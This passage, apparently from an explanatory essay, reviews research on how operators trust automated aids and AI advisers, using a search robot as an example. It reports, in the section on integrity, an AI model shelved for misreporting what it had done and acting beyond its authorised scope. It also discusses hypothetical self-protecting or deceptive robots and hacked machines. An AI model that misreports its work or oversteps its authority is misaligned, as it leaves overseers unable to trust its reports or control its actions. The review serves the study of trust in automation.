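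Later studies support the comparison. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite work by De Vries and others in which the gap between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted whether people or the system had control. Participants also had a basic bias towards their own abilities. The paper cites another study in which people whose self-confidence exceeded their trust were especially likely to disregard automated advice in familiar settings.

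This is a useful description of behaviour, but as advice to operators it leaves out how common threats are and how serious each mistake would be. It also assumes that people's self-confidence is accurate, and Zhang and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate their competence when a task appears easy, as judging an office with desks and an open window might, even if the room contains gas.

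### Mistakes a person wouldn't make

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson directly tested what people infer when a machine fails on an easy case. Their participants did a perceptual task, looking for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, its errors were either misses or false alarms, and they occurred either on difficult trials only or on both difficult and easy ones.

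In both experiments, people whose aid had made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials than people whose aid had failed only on difficult trials. They also lowered their criterion, reporting targets on weaker evidence, and performed worse overall. Their distrust was more clearly mistaken in the first experiment, where the aid missed only easy targets and was dependable on the difficult trials. In the second, the aid with easy errors also made difficult ones, so some caution was reasonable.

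Inferring from a mistake on an easy task that someone will fail at harder ones works well enough when we judge people. Someone who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do long division, because people mostly agree on which sums are hard. For the same reason, if a colleague missed a man standing in the middle of a room, we would worry that he would miss anything.

Tasks that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for machines, and vice versa. A heat sensor might miss a person standing in plain sight in front of a hot radiator but easily detect someone hidden behind a thin partition. Suppose the team uses one of two robots to search 100 rooms, half of them easy for people to judge and half hard.

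| Correct judgements | 50 easy rooms | 50 hard rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 49 | 30 | 79 |
| Robot A | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Robot B | 40 | 45 | 85 |

The robots are equally accurate, but Robot B makes ten mistakes that look stupid and Robot A makes none. An operator who relied on their own eyes in the easy rooms and on the robot in the hard ones would be right 84 times with Robot A and 94 times with Robot B. If the operator ignored Robot B everywhere because of those ten mistakes, they would be right only 79 times. Robot B looks less competent but is the better partner, provided that the operator can tell an easy room from a hard one and still trusts the robot in the hard rooms despite its mistakes in the easy ones.

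Sometimes a blunder is a sign of general failure. If the robot missed the man because its software had crashed or its lens was covered in soot, it will miss people in the hard rooms too. The operator needs to know whether the failure was general or limited to that case. Madhavan and colleagues suggest telling people specifically what an aid can't do, so that they can compare its accuracy with their own case by case. An operator who already knew about the radiator problem would have less need for an explanation afterwards.

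Zhang and colleagues give a simpler reason for the damage: errors on easy tasks are more noticeable. The two accounts are compatible, but noticeability alone explains only why trust falls, not why people would also distrust the machine on difficult targets, unless they assume that its competence is the same across tasks.

Misses and false alarms had similar effects in the second experiment, but researchers disagree about whether that holds generally. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* concludes that alerting systems prone to misses appear to harm performance, and that designers have good reason to accept more false alarms. A ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved accuracy and performance on a second task. Participants in that study did two tasks at once, which may explain the difference. A false alarm interrupts the other task briefly, whereas an operator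 who fears misses has to keep watching.

### Do people expect perfection?

A common explanation for harsh reactions to machine error is the "perfect automation schema", the expectation that automation will perform flawlessly. The first error would shock a person who expected none. Zhang and colleagues report that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, and suggest that expecting perfection may be a cause.

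The best evidence that disagreement changes beliefs about a machine's ability comes from Dzindolet and others, whose findings Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015) recount in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*. People with no experience of an aid tended to think it trustworthy, sometimes wrongly. Once they had worked with it, they tended to neglect it, even when it did better than they did. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this neglect.

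High expectations followed by disappointment would produce that pattern, but the effect of the feedback suggests another cause. People can notice an aid's mistakes when they are sure of the answer, but they can't notice their own, or they would have corrected them. Even an operator with modest expectations of machines could therefore conclude that the aid makes more mistakes than they do. Feedback would correct this belief by revealing the operator's errors.

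Zhang and colleagues describe two other experiments that suggest different answers. In a simulated warehouse, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, though it was 75 per cent reliable for everyone. The groups told 60 and 75 per cent underestimated its reliability, and the group told 90 per cent came closer to the truth. If disappointed expectations were the problem, the last group should have judged the aid most harshly. In a simulated X-ray task, however, Pop and others found that people with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to changes in its reliability. That sensitivity could reflect disappointment or just attention.

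People often start with a high opinion of machines, but the evidence that they demand perfection is weaker. Some may well demand it. In the convoy simulation, people who thought automation either works perfectly or is useless trusted the robot a little less than others did.

### Forty trials of gaining and losing trust

Yang and colleagues measured trust after every decision, rather than once at the end as most experiments do, so they could see how it changed with each combination of the person's answer, the machine's advice and the result. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each, then gave them an unrelated memory task. In each of 40 trials, participants then tried to pick the picture they had seen from a pair. They chose, rated their confidence, saw an algorithm's recommendation and chose again. They then found out whether their final choice was right and rated their trust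 in the algorithm from 0 to 100.

Like the drone experiments, the task tested visual memory. The algorithm was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how often.

| First answer | Algorithm | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right, after switching | +1.9 |
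| Wrong | Right | Wrong, after refusing to switch | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right, after refusing to switch | -3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong, after switching | -5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | -4.2 |

The person and the algorithm disagreed in the middle four rows, and trust rose in two of them. Even people who had rejected correct advice trusted the algorithm more once they learned it had been right. Disagreement did no lasting harm to trust when immediate feedback showed that the algorithm was right.

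Trust also depended on the outcome. Trust in the algorithm fell 5.0 points when bad advice misled people and 3.7 points when they ignored it, although the advice was equally wrong. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. If anything, I'd expect a perfectly rational judge to lose less trust after being misled, because people presumably switched to the algorithm's answer when they were unsure, and a mistake on a hard pair is weaker evidence against the algorithm than a mistake on an easy one.

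Trust also depended, though less clearly, on whether the person could have succeeded alone. Good advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Bad advice seemed to lower trust more when the first answer had been right (5.0 points, against 4.2). This would fit the easy-error experiments, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A correct first answer is also only a rough sign of an easy case, since a person guessing between two pictures will be right half the time.

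If trust in the machine changes with how well the person did alone, as Yang and colleagues point out, trust and self-confidence are probably not independent. This complicates Lee and Moray's account, which treats them as separate quantities that an operator weighs against each other.

Errors lowered trust about three times as much as successes raised it. This would be sensible in someone trying to tell a good aid from a mediocre one, though researchers often read it as a bias against machines. Suppose a good aid is right 90 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 70 per cent. A mistake is three times as likely to come from the mediocre aid, but a correct answer is only about 1.3 times as likely to come from the good one, so it takes more than four correct answers to make up for one mistake.

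The small changes in trust added up to a ranking that matched the algorithms' reliability. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the algorithm with 70 per cent reliability, 74 for the one with 80 and 82 for the one with 90. Each error or success seemed to affect trust about as much in every group, but the least reliable algorithm made more errors.

To form a ranking like this, people need a series of cases from a source they can recognise. Zhang and colleagues had students judge whether a briefly shown shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with aids that were right 82 or 50 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, each aid had its own session and avatar. When a second experiment mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability had less influence on performance, and the accuracy of each suggestion mattered more. A fire crew that gets a different robot each week, or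 the same robot with new software, would have similar difficulty learning how reliable its reports are.

### When nobody says who was right

Participants in the picture experiment learned the answer within seconds. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested what happens without that feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Their questions covered physics, probability, logic and facts, so they tested knowledge and reasoning rather than perception.

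Participants answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
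|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct participants, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct participants, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Trust started high. People learned to discount the bad assistant, though not completely, when feedback showed them its errors. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference (the gap between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant).

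Part of this result follows from the design. The first four questions were two that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly, and every assistant agreed with two of their answers and disagreed with two. Without feedback, participants who judged the assistants by agreement couldn't tell the perfect one from the useless one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this could have kept participants from learning in a way that had worked in earlier studies. Outside the laboratory, people are right more often than not when they feel sure, so an adviser's agreement would be some evidence of its accuracy. The experiments show that people couldn't recognise a bad adviser from its arguments alone.

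In the early conversations of the second experiment, people without feedback were less willing to adopt an opposing answer from the assistant that was always wrong (53 per cent) than from the one that was always right (83 per cent). They resisted many of the wrong assistant's claims, but those claims didn't lower their trust in it later. In the target-detection experiments, by contrast, errors on easy trials lowered people's trust on difficult ones. This may be because a visible target is hard to dispute, whereas someone who disagrees with an assistant about physics can suspect that both are partly right. If so, contradicting what people see would reduce their trust in a machine more than contradicting what they believe, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

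In the last experiment, some participants had a human adviser instead of an AI, and everyone received feedback. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 per cent, which is no clear difference. The AI had also been far more persuasive than the human advisers in the first conversation, so its persuasiveness had more room to decline. This fits the idea that people begin with high expectations of machines, although the AI was also better at explaining its answers.

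The assistants were language models (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last) instructed to argue for whatever answer the researchers had assigned, so their wrong answers weren't ordinary mistakes. Participants who received feedback while working with the always-wrong assistant knew that it was often wrong, but rated error and deliberate deception as about equally likely reasons. A bad record can lower an operator's estimate of a machine's ability even when a lack of ability didn't cause the errors.

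### Knowing when to say nothing

A robot's accuracy at a task is different from its ability to predict its own errors. Imagine three robots that would each be right in 80 of 100 rooms if they reported on all of them. The first reports on every room. The second withholds its reports on the 25 rooms where its readings are most doubtful, and where it would have made 15 of its 20 errors. It is right in 70 of the 75 rooms it reports on, or 93 per cent. The third withholds 25 reports at random and is still right in only 80 per cent of the rooms it reports on.

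All three robots are equally competent at the task, but the second robot's alarms deserve more weight when they contradict the operator. The operator would have trouble telling the second robot from the third, because both leave a quarter of the rooms without a report, and might also mistake a withheld report for an all-clear.

Developers are now building AI systems that abstain in this way when their advice is likely to be poor. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to such systems when they give general advice about personal finance. The 455 participants each made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement, and could revise each one after seeing the AI's response. One group received advice on all eight decisions, while the other twice saw the message "No advice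 available." That second group had read that the AI would give recommendations when it judged them to be beneficial, but the researchers had randomly chosen which decisions got no advice. The AI was therefore like the third robot, though participants had reason to think it was like the second.

Participants never found out which answers were right. On the last two decisions, when the AI advised everyone, people who rated themselves highly on financial skills accepted its advice 53 per cent of the time if it had sometimes abstained and 38 per cent if it never had. The others accepted it 68 per cent of the time if it had abstained and 73 per cent if it hadn't, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-rated skill mattered rather than actual accuracy, as we would expect if people compare a machine with their opinion of themselves.

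Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether abstaining made the AI seem more aware of its limits, and so more credible when it did give advice. They found no sign that it raised the self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations relative to other people's. They favour the explanation that confident people get tired of reconciling their own judgement with constant advice. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 out of 5, against 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this relief raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a raw difference of 15, so most of the effect is still unexplained.

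The timing suggests that the AI's abstentions prevented a loss of patience. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent over the session when the AI always advised, although all its advice was sound. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance went from 61 to 67 per cent, hardly a change in a group that small. Operators can evidently become less willing to listen even when the machine makes no errors, and a researcher who saw only the falling acceptance might wrongly conclude that they had come to doubt its ability.

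Operators can't learn from silence alone whether a machine withholds the reports that are more likely to be wrong, because they never see those reports. A fire service could test this before deploying a robot by logging the reports it withholds during trials and checking them against what was in the rooms. If the withheld reports were at least as accurate as the others, operators could not use the robot's silences to judge how far to trust its next alarm.

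## Does it matter whether the machine seems to be on the operator's side?

A test record shows how often a robot's warnings are right, but not whom they are meant to protect. Suppose the search robot reports a threat in the room that looks empty, and the operator knows the robot's owner wants it back undamaged. The sensor may be working perfectly even though the room is safe for people, because the threat could be a puddle that would ruin the robot's motors.

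Even if a robot has no intentions, its designers decided whose losses it should avoid. An operator who judges how benevolent the robot is may be judging that decision.

| Whose interest the robot serves | When it warns the team to stay out | How this could mislead the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Whenever the operator might be hurt, even if the chance is small | It keeps the team out of many safe rooms |
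| The mission | When going in would make the search less likely to succeed | It accepts risks that the operator wouldn't |
| A third party, such as an injured person inside | Rarely, because delay harms that person | It stays silent about moderate danger |
| The robot's owner | When the robot could be damaged or the owner could be sued | Its warnings may have nothing to do with the team's safety |

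The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that most research on trust in teams and machines assumes a shared goal. It says that goals could diverge in fast-changing, adversarial settings, where broader strategy may conflict with the aims of particular units. A robot could then serve the mission and still give advice that is bad for the operator.

People don't necessarily distrust a machine for putting others first. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), advisers who recommended sacrificing one individual for the common good scored 4.66 for trustworthiness on a 0-to-7 scale, and advisers who recommended doing nothing scored 3.92. Participants rated human and robot advisers similarly for moral trustworthiness. Operators might trust a machine less if it recommended sacrificing them.

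### A warning that protects the robot

We can calculate how much the robot's purpose should matter. As before, the robot has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and the operator has rates of 80 and 20 per cent. Assume that half of all rooms contain a threat to people.

Suppose that a fifth of the safe rooms contain something that would damage only the robot. A self-protecting robot raises the same alarm in 90 per cent of these rooms and in 10 per cent of the other safe rooms, so it raises the alarm in 26 per cent of safe rooms overall. A third robot protects the operator so cautiously that it raises an alarm in 98 per cent of dangerous rooms and 30 per cent of safe ones.

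| Robot | Chance of a threat if it warns and the operator sees nothing | Chance of a threat if it is silent and the operator sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 2.7% |
| Protects itself | 46% | 3.3% |
| Protects the operator very cautiously | 45% | 0.7% |

Warnings meant to protect the robot and warnings meant to protect the operator deserve almost equal weight. An operator would be wrong to trust the third robot's alarm more because it is meant to protect them, since excessive caution causes false alarms just as self-protection does.

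The protective robot's silence is more informative. A team that stays out whenever the chance of a threat is above 1 per cent could go in when this robot is silent, but not when either of the others is. In practice, the self-protecting robot's silence might be even less informative than the table suggests, because a robot built to avoid damage to itself need not report a gas that poisons people but leaves machines unharmed.

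Most of this problem disappears if the robot reports what it has detected. A report such as "water on the floor" lets the operator decide whether the hazard matters to people, regardless of what the robot's designers wanted it to protect.

### What would make a machine seem benevolent?

David Atkinson, a researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, led a three-year project for the US Air Force on benevolence in autonomous systems. He was particularly interested in disaster rescue, where frightened victims may refuse to cooperate with a rescuer they don't trust. A robot's instructions could easily contradict what a victim sees, for example if it told them to leave by a corridor that looked more dangerous than the room they were in.

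Atkinson (2015), in *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, broke the belief that someone is benevolent into several others.

| Belief | What the person believes about the other party | Example for the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | It cares about their needs and isn't exploiting their dependence on it | The alarm is meant to keep the team safe |
| No hidden ill will | It is credible and has no concealed aim that would harm them | It isn't saying "threat" to avoid a wet floor |
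| Favourable disposition and intention | It is inclined to help and will do so if circumstances allow | It would warn the team even if this delayed its own search |
| Predictability | Its intentions will remain stable | It would give the same warning tomorrow |
| Competence | It can achieve something of value to them | It can detect what harms people |

Atkinson argued that without these beliefs, people may see the other party as merely helpful. He expected the belief about ill will to matter most at the start of a relationship, when suspicion can quickly end trust. Mayer and colleagues expected the influence of benevolence to grow as the relationship developed. The two claims are compatible if people first check for signs of malice and only later learn whether someone cares about them.

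Two other things can strengthen an impression of benevolence but are not enough to create it, and the first is similarity. For *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, Atkinson and Clark (2013) interviewed people involved with Robonaut, NASA's robotic assistant for astronauts. The astronauts said that safety and predictability were the key to their trust, but the developers said that dressing the robot in a spacesuit finally overcame the astronauts' distrust. This is only an anecdote, but if it is true, the robot's appearance overcame a distrust that its record had not.

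The other is acting against one's own interest, as a firefighter does by entering a burning building. A robot that went into the suspect room first might make a similar impression, but only on an operator who thought the robot had something to lose.

Atkinson's list is so broad that it would be difficult to test the effect of benevolence separately. The 1995 article describes a kind but inept mentor as benevolent and lacking in ability. By Atkinson's definition, the same mentor would not be benevolent, because the definition requires competence. An operator who lost faith in the robot's sensor would then have to consider the robot less benevolent, even if they had no doubts about its purpose.

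### Does the machine have a choice?

In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, Atkinson said that people give less credit for help they think someone was compelled to give. We presume that a person acts freely, then look for signs that they were following orders or the rules of their profession. We presume the opposite about machines, because we think of them as programmed. But Atkinson cited studies suggesting that people begin to see a machine as making choices once its behaviour is complex and somewhat unpredictable. He suspected that this comes from an innate need to explain others' behaviour in terms of their intentions.

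This unpredictability is a problem for Atkinson's theory, because he also thought that a benevolent party must be predictable. A robot that always warned the team about gas would seem to have no more choice than a gas alarm, while one that warned them only sometimes would seem to have a choice but would protect them poorly. His answer is that the robot's choices must consistently favour certain outcomes. For instance, a robot could vary its route and wording between buildings but reliably warn people about danger. Atkinson and Clark left open whether people must believe a machine has a choice before they can see it as benevolent.

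Atkinson also wanted to turn these beliefs into requirements for engineers. He gave Muehlhauser some early examples and warned that it was too soon to judge their quality:

- The system volunteers information that is important to people.
- It discloses any disposition that could harm a person's interests.
- It recognises when its own behaviour could harm a person's interests.

The second requirement would help a great deal with the self-protecting robot. If the robot disclosed that it treats water as a threat, the operator would know to give a bare alarm less weight. But the disclosure would probably make the robot seem less benevolent, so a designer who wanted operators to judge the robot accurately might have to accept a lower benevolence rating.

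The third is much harder to meet. A robot that has mistaken a radiator for a person can't detect that the alarm is false, so it can't recognise that it is delaying the team for nothing. Atkinson acknowledged that his examples contained very hard problems, and said that the project addressed what such systems should do rather than how to build them.

### What Atkinson's project found

Atkinson planned to test these ideas in an immersive simulation of a warehouse disaster that would make participants feel they were in danger. A robot would offer to rescue them, and the main question was whether people who thought it benevolent would be more willing to cooperate. His team designed the study and built the simulation, but had not completed the trials when the project ended in April 2015, so they could not answer that question.

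In an online survey, experts in autonomous systems and people who make decisions about their use rated the importance of 28 qualities related to competence, predictability, openness and safety. They gave the highest ratings to achieving the desired result and not causing harm. They then read six scenarios and chose whether to rely on a human, an autonomous system or something else. The qualities they had rated as important did not predict their choices, and no quality increased reliance in every scenario. Personality mattered in some cases and tolerance for particular kinds of risk in others.

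Atkinson took the survey as evidence that ideas about trust between people apply to machines. That may be right for the four groups of qualities the survey covered, but benevolence was not one of them. The survey is more useful as a reason to run experiments. If experts can't say in advance which qualities will influence them, we probably won't learn much by asking operators whether they care about a robot's intentions. We would have to change the robot's apparent intentions and watch what operators do.

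### Losing points by accident or by theft

Tiffany Clark, a lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School (not the Clark who worked with Atkinson), ran an experiment of this kind, described in *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation* (Clark, 2018). In it, 106 people worked with an AI teammate called BRIAN. They earned points in visual searches and could invest them in BRIAN, which then decided how to share the profits. BRIAN lost all the invested points through an error in one condition and stole them in the other.

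Participants lost their whole investment in both cases, but the apparent reason for the loss differed. In Clark's thesis, *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), people reported significantly less trust in BRIAN after the theft than after the error. Their reported trust matched their investments more closely than it matched their reliance on BRIAN. Behaviour also differed more between the two conditions among people who had invested more, which is unsurprising, since they had more to lose.

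Clark suggests that investment may be a better measure of trust than reliance, but the two may measure different things. An investor depends on BRIAN's intentions as well as its skill. An agent that would steal the investment can still be good at visual searches, and may have no reason to lie about what it finds. Similarly, an operator could resent a robot for protecting itself and still sensibly heed its gas alarm.

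The experiment shows that deliberate harm by a machine can reduce reported trust more than the same harm done by accident. It doesn't isolate the effect of benevolence, because stealing from a teammate is both unkind and dishonest. Clark used "perceived benevolence" in the title of the earlier presentation but classified the theft as a violation of integrity.

Alarcon and colleagues came closer to separating the two in their maze game, in which some partners collected boxes that paid only themselves. The type of violation made no significant difference to how much money participants risked, but the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. Clark had more participants and compared an accident with a theft, which is much harder to misread than a partner's choice of boxes.

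A machine's apparent loyalty should sometimes change how the operator reads its sensor reports. Clark notes that hackers could turn a benevolently designed machine against its users. An attacker who wanted to keep rescuers away from a casualty might make the robot report threats where the team was needed. The robot would then be more harmful because it is good at finding people.

### Does benevolence matter more in a conflict?

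Matthews and colleagues suggest that it does matter, drawing on a meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange of experiments with social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each person gains by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Suppose two players each have $10 to keep or give to the other, and the experimenter triples every gift. If both give, each ends up with $30, but a player who keeps their money while the other gives ends up with $40. If the experimenter instead adds only 20 per cent to each gift, two givers end up with $12 each and a lone keeper with $22. The conflict of interest is sharper in the second game because the players gain little by cooperating and can still gain a lot by being selfish.

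Balliet and Van Lange found that trust predicted cooperation more strongly when this conflict was greater. They attributed this to benevolence, because people strongly tempted to be selfish will cooperate only if they expect the other party to resist that temptation. Matthews and colleagues think benevolence could be especially important for cooperation with AI when conflict is high, but say nobody has tested this with machines.

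The argument is hard to apply to our operator mainly because it concerns conflicts of interest. The robot may be designed to keep the team safe, as the operator wants, and its assessment may differ from the operator's only on whether the room contains a threat. That gives the operator a reason to doubt the robot's ability, but less reason to doubt its loyalty. The meta-analysis also covers trust in general and did not isolate benevolence, which is the researchers' explanation for the result.

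Bayes' rule gives another reason to expect the same pattern. If the robot reports a threat and the operator sees one too, the chance that it is real is 97 per cent with the original robot and 93 per cent with the self-protecting one. If the operator sees nothing, the chances are 69 and 46 per cent. The robot's purpose hardly matters when the two agree, but it could change what the operator should do when they disagree. A robot that raised false alarms in 26 per cent of safe rooms because of a poor sensor would produce the same figures as the self-protecting one, so the effect isn't specific to benevolence.

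A disagreement can also make an operator suspect a conflict of interest that they hadn't considered. If they initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is protecting itself, one alarm in a room where they see nothing should raise that to 27 per cent. An operator who took a single odd alarm as proof that the robot was protecting itself would be overreacting.

A proper test of the claim would have to vary conflicts over goals and conflicts over perception separately. Some participants would work with a robot that shared their goal, and others with one that gained something if they withdrew. Each robot's reports would sometimes match what participants saw and sometimes contradict it. If the argument from human cooperation is right, beliefs about the robot's benevolence should affect reliance most when its goal differs from the participant's, even if its report matches what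 the participant sees in the room.

### Friendly words and sound judgement

Designers may try to make a robot seem benevolent by having it talk kindly. Matthews and colleagues describe a study that paired US Air Force fighter pilots with an automated teammate in a simulated mission. In that study, benevolent communication improved collaboration. They also report that people found a chatbot more benevolent when its style was warm and humanlike than when it was technical.

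Better collaboration is valuable because a pilot who ignores a capable teammate gets no benefit from it. But a pilot who collaborates well may still not know when the teammate is wrong, and friendly language could make people follow good and bad advice alike.

Suppose operators who see no threat themselves follow half of the robot's warnings, and a friendlier voice raises this to 70 per cent whether or not the warning is correct. If half of all rooms contain threats, 69 per cent of these warnings are right, and the friendlier voice raises the share of correct judgements from 50 to 58 per cent. If only a tenth of rooms contain threats, 20 per cent of these warnings are right, and the voice lowers that share from 50 to 38 per cent. The voice makes operators rely on the robot more without making them better at telling true alarms from false ones, so it helps if they were relying on the robot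 too little and does harm if they were already relying on it too much.

Seeming warm may not make people more likely to follow a robot if they judge its kindness and competence separately. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. Users who saw an AI assistant as more personlike also tended to believe it was more benevolent (a standardised coefficient of 0.34), even after the analysis accounted for how intelligent it seemed. Seeing it as personlike was not significantly associated with beliefs about its ability or integrity. The data are correlational, so people who already felt that the assistant cared about them may have come to see it as a person.

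An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) is consistent with this. Making an AI more humanlike raised people's moral trust in it by 0.39 points but had no significant effect on their trust in its performance. Sycophantic answers raised moral trust by 0.59 points and performance trust by 0.46. A humanlike manner may therefore harm accurate judgement less than flattery does, although neither study had a machine contradict what people saw.

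A kind tone is weak evidence of benevolence, because a manufacturer can easily give one to any robot. If robots built to protect their operators and robots built to protect themselves are equally likely to say "I'm worried about you", hearing it doesn't help an operator tell which kind of robot is speaking. Atkinson and Clark wanted a machine's social signals to reflect its actual state, and warned that otherwise behaviour designed to win trust becomes "dangerous and deceptive puppetry".

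A fire service could get better evidence by testing the robot in some rooms that are hazardous only to machines and others that are hazardous only to people. If it raised alarms about puddles but not about poisonous gas, operators would know it was protecting itself rather than people, even if it sounded concerned for them.

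## How do honesty and consistent principles affect trust in a dissenting machine?

In the 1995 model, a party has integrity if it keeps to principles that the person trusting it can accept. An operator can't see a search robot's principles, and the robot may not have any. But testers, and sometimes operators, can check whether it behaves as an honest and principled colleague would.

| Part of integrity | What to check | How the search robot could fail |
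|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | Whether the report matches what the machine recorded and did | It reports a room as searched when it never went in |
| Accurate confidence | Whether reports made with 80 per cent certainty are right about 80 per cent of the time | It claims 80 per cent certainty but is right 60 per cent of the time |
| Consistency | Whether the same evidence leads to the same report | It raises an alarm over one heat reading and ignores an identical one next door |
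| Staying within the rules | Whether it does only what the operator has authorised | It forces open a door that the operator told it to leave shut |

These checks measure the robot's actual integrity. Questionnaires record its perceived integrity, which is the operator's opinion and can differ. Operators might rate a confident-sounding robot well even if it claimed a search it never made, or rate an honest robot badly for reporting threats that nobody can see.

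A robot's report can be honest and still be wrong, as when it reports a person because a warm radiator produces the same reading. But a robot misleads the operator if it declares a room safe without checking, even if the room turns out to be safe.

Overstated confidence does the most harm when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the robot reports a threat with 80 per cent certainty and the operator sees nothing, which has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 as before. If the robot's figure is accurate, odds of 4 to 1 become even, so the chance of a threat is 50 per cent. If such reports are right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 27 per cent. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which people generally trusted a machine more when it stated its certainty, and lost less trust when its advice was wrong. This is a good reason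 to state certainty, but only if the percentages are accurate, which an operator can't tell from one report.

OpenAI cancelled the release of an AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026 after finding problems with its truthfulness and rule-keeping. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story from September, describes how the model sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. The model also did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

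In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, the previous version never went beyond the authorised target, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, whereas an older model without its usual safeguards did so 48 per cent of the time. A good result for one version evidently doesn't guarantee the same from the next. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. A search robot that asked permission at every door would be easy to control but slow.

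### Error, deceit or principled dissent

When the robot reports a threat in a room that looks empty, the operator may think it is mistaken, is deceiving them, or is correctly following a rule they would prefer to set aside. The right response depends on which is true.

| Explanation | What has happened | What the operator should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The robot reported what its sensor recorded, but the sensor misread the room | Take another reading, preferably with a different kind of sensor |
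| Deceit | The report doesn't match what the sensor recorded | Disregard the report, check the recording and stop using the robot until someone finds the cause |
| Principled dissent | The report is accurate, and the robot's advice follows an agreed rule | Find out what the rule is and whether it suits this case |

Suppose the robot estimates a 20 per cent chance of a threat and advises the team to stay out, because the fire service has told it to do so whenever the chance exceeds 10 per cent. The operator thinks the room is probably safe, and the robot's estimate implies the same, so they disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. The operator should therefore ask whether the fire service meant the rule to apply when, say, an injured colleague is inside. A robot that declines a command because of such a rule is also dissenting on principle.

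Deceit can make a robot's report uninformative. At a base rate of 50 per cent, if the operator sees nothing but our original robot raises an alarm, the chance of a threat is 69 per cent. If the robot reports a threat whatever its sensor records, its alarm adds no information, and the chance is 20 per cent.

A single contradiction is weak evidence of deceit, though. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has altered one robot in 50 so that it reports a threat in every room. An unaltered robot reports a threat where the operator sees nothing in 13 per cent of rooms, and an altered one in 50 per cent. After one such conflict, the chance that the operator has an altered robot rises from 2 per cent to only 7 per cent.

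Comparing the report with the sensor's recording would be a much better test. The recording should come from a separate system, because a machine that misreports its actions might also produce a misleading log.

### A weak sensor or a deliberate risk

Operators often have to rely on the machine's own account of why it gave bad advice. Kox and colleagues tested how two such accounts affect beliefs about a guide's ability, benevolence and integrity. The machine behaved selfishly in earlier experiments, such as the one in which an AI teammate stole points. Kox and colleagues wanted behavior that designers might plausibly build into a military robot, so their guide put a participant at risk to save time.

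The 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, each played two reconnaissance missions in a simulation that resembled a first-person video game. They followed a guide with a sensor for hidden explosives. The guide was a human soldier for half of the participants and a four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled the guide in both cases, but participants with the robot believed it was autonomous.

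The guide's first instruction took the participant safely past an explosive. After the second, an explosion a few metres ahead startled the participant but did no harm. In one mission, the guide then explained that it had advised the participant incorrectly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it explained that it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged the danger. Participants rated the guide from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

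| Explanation and belief | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

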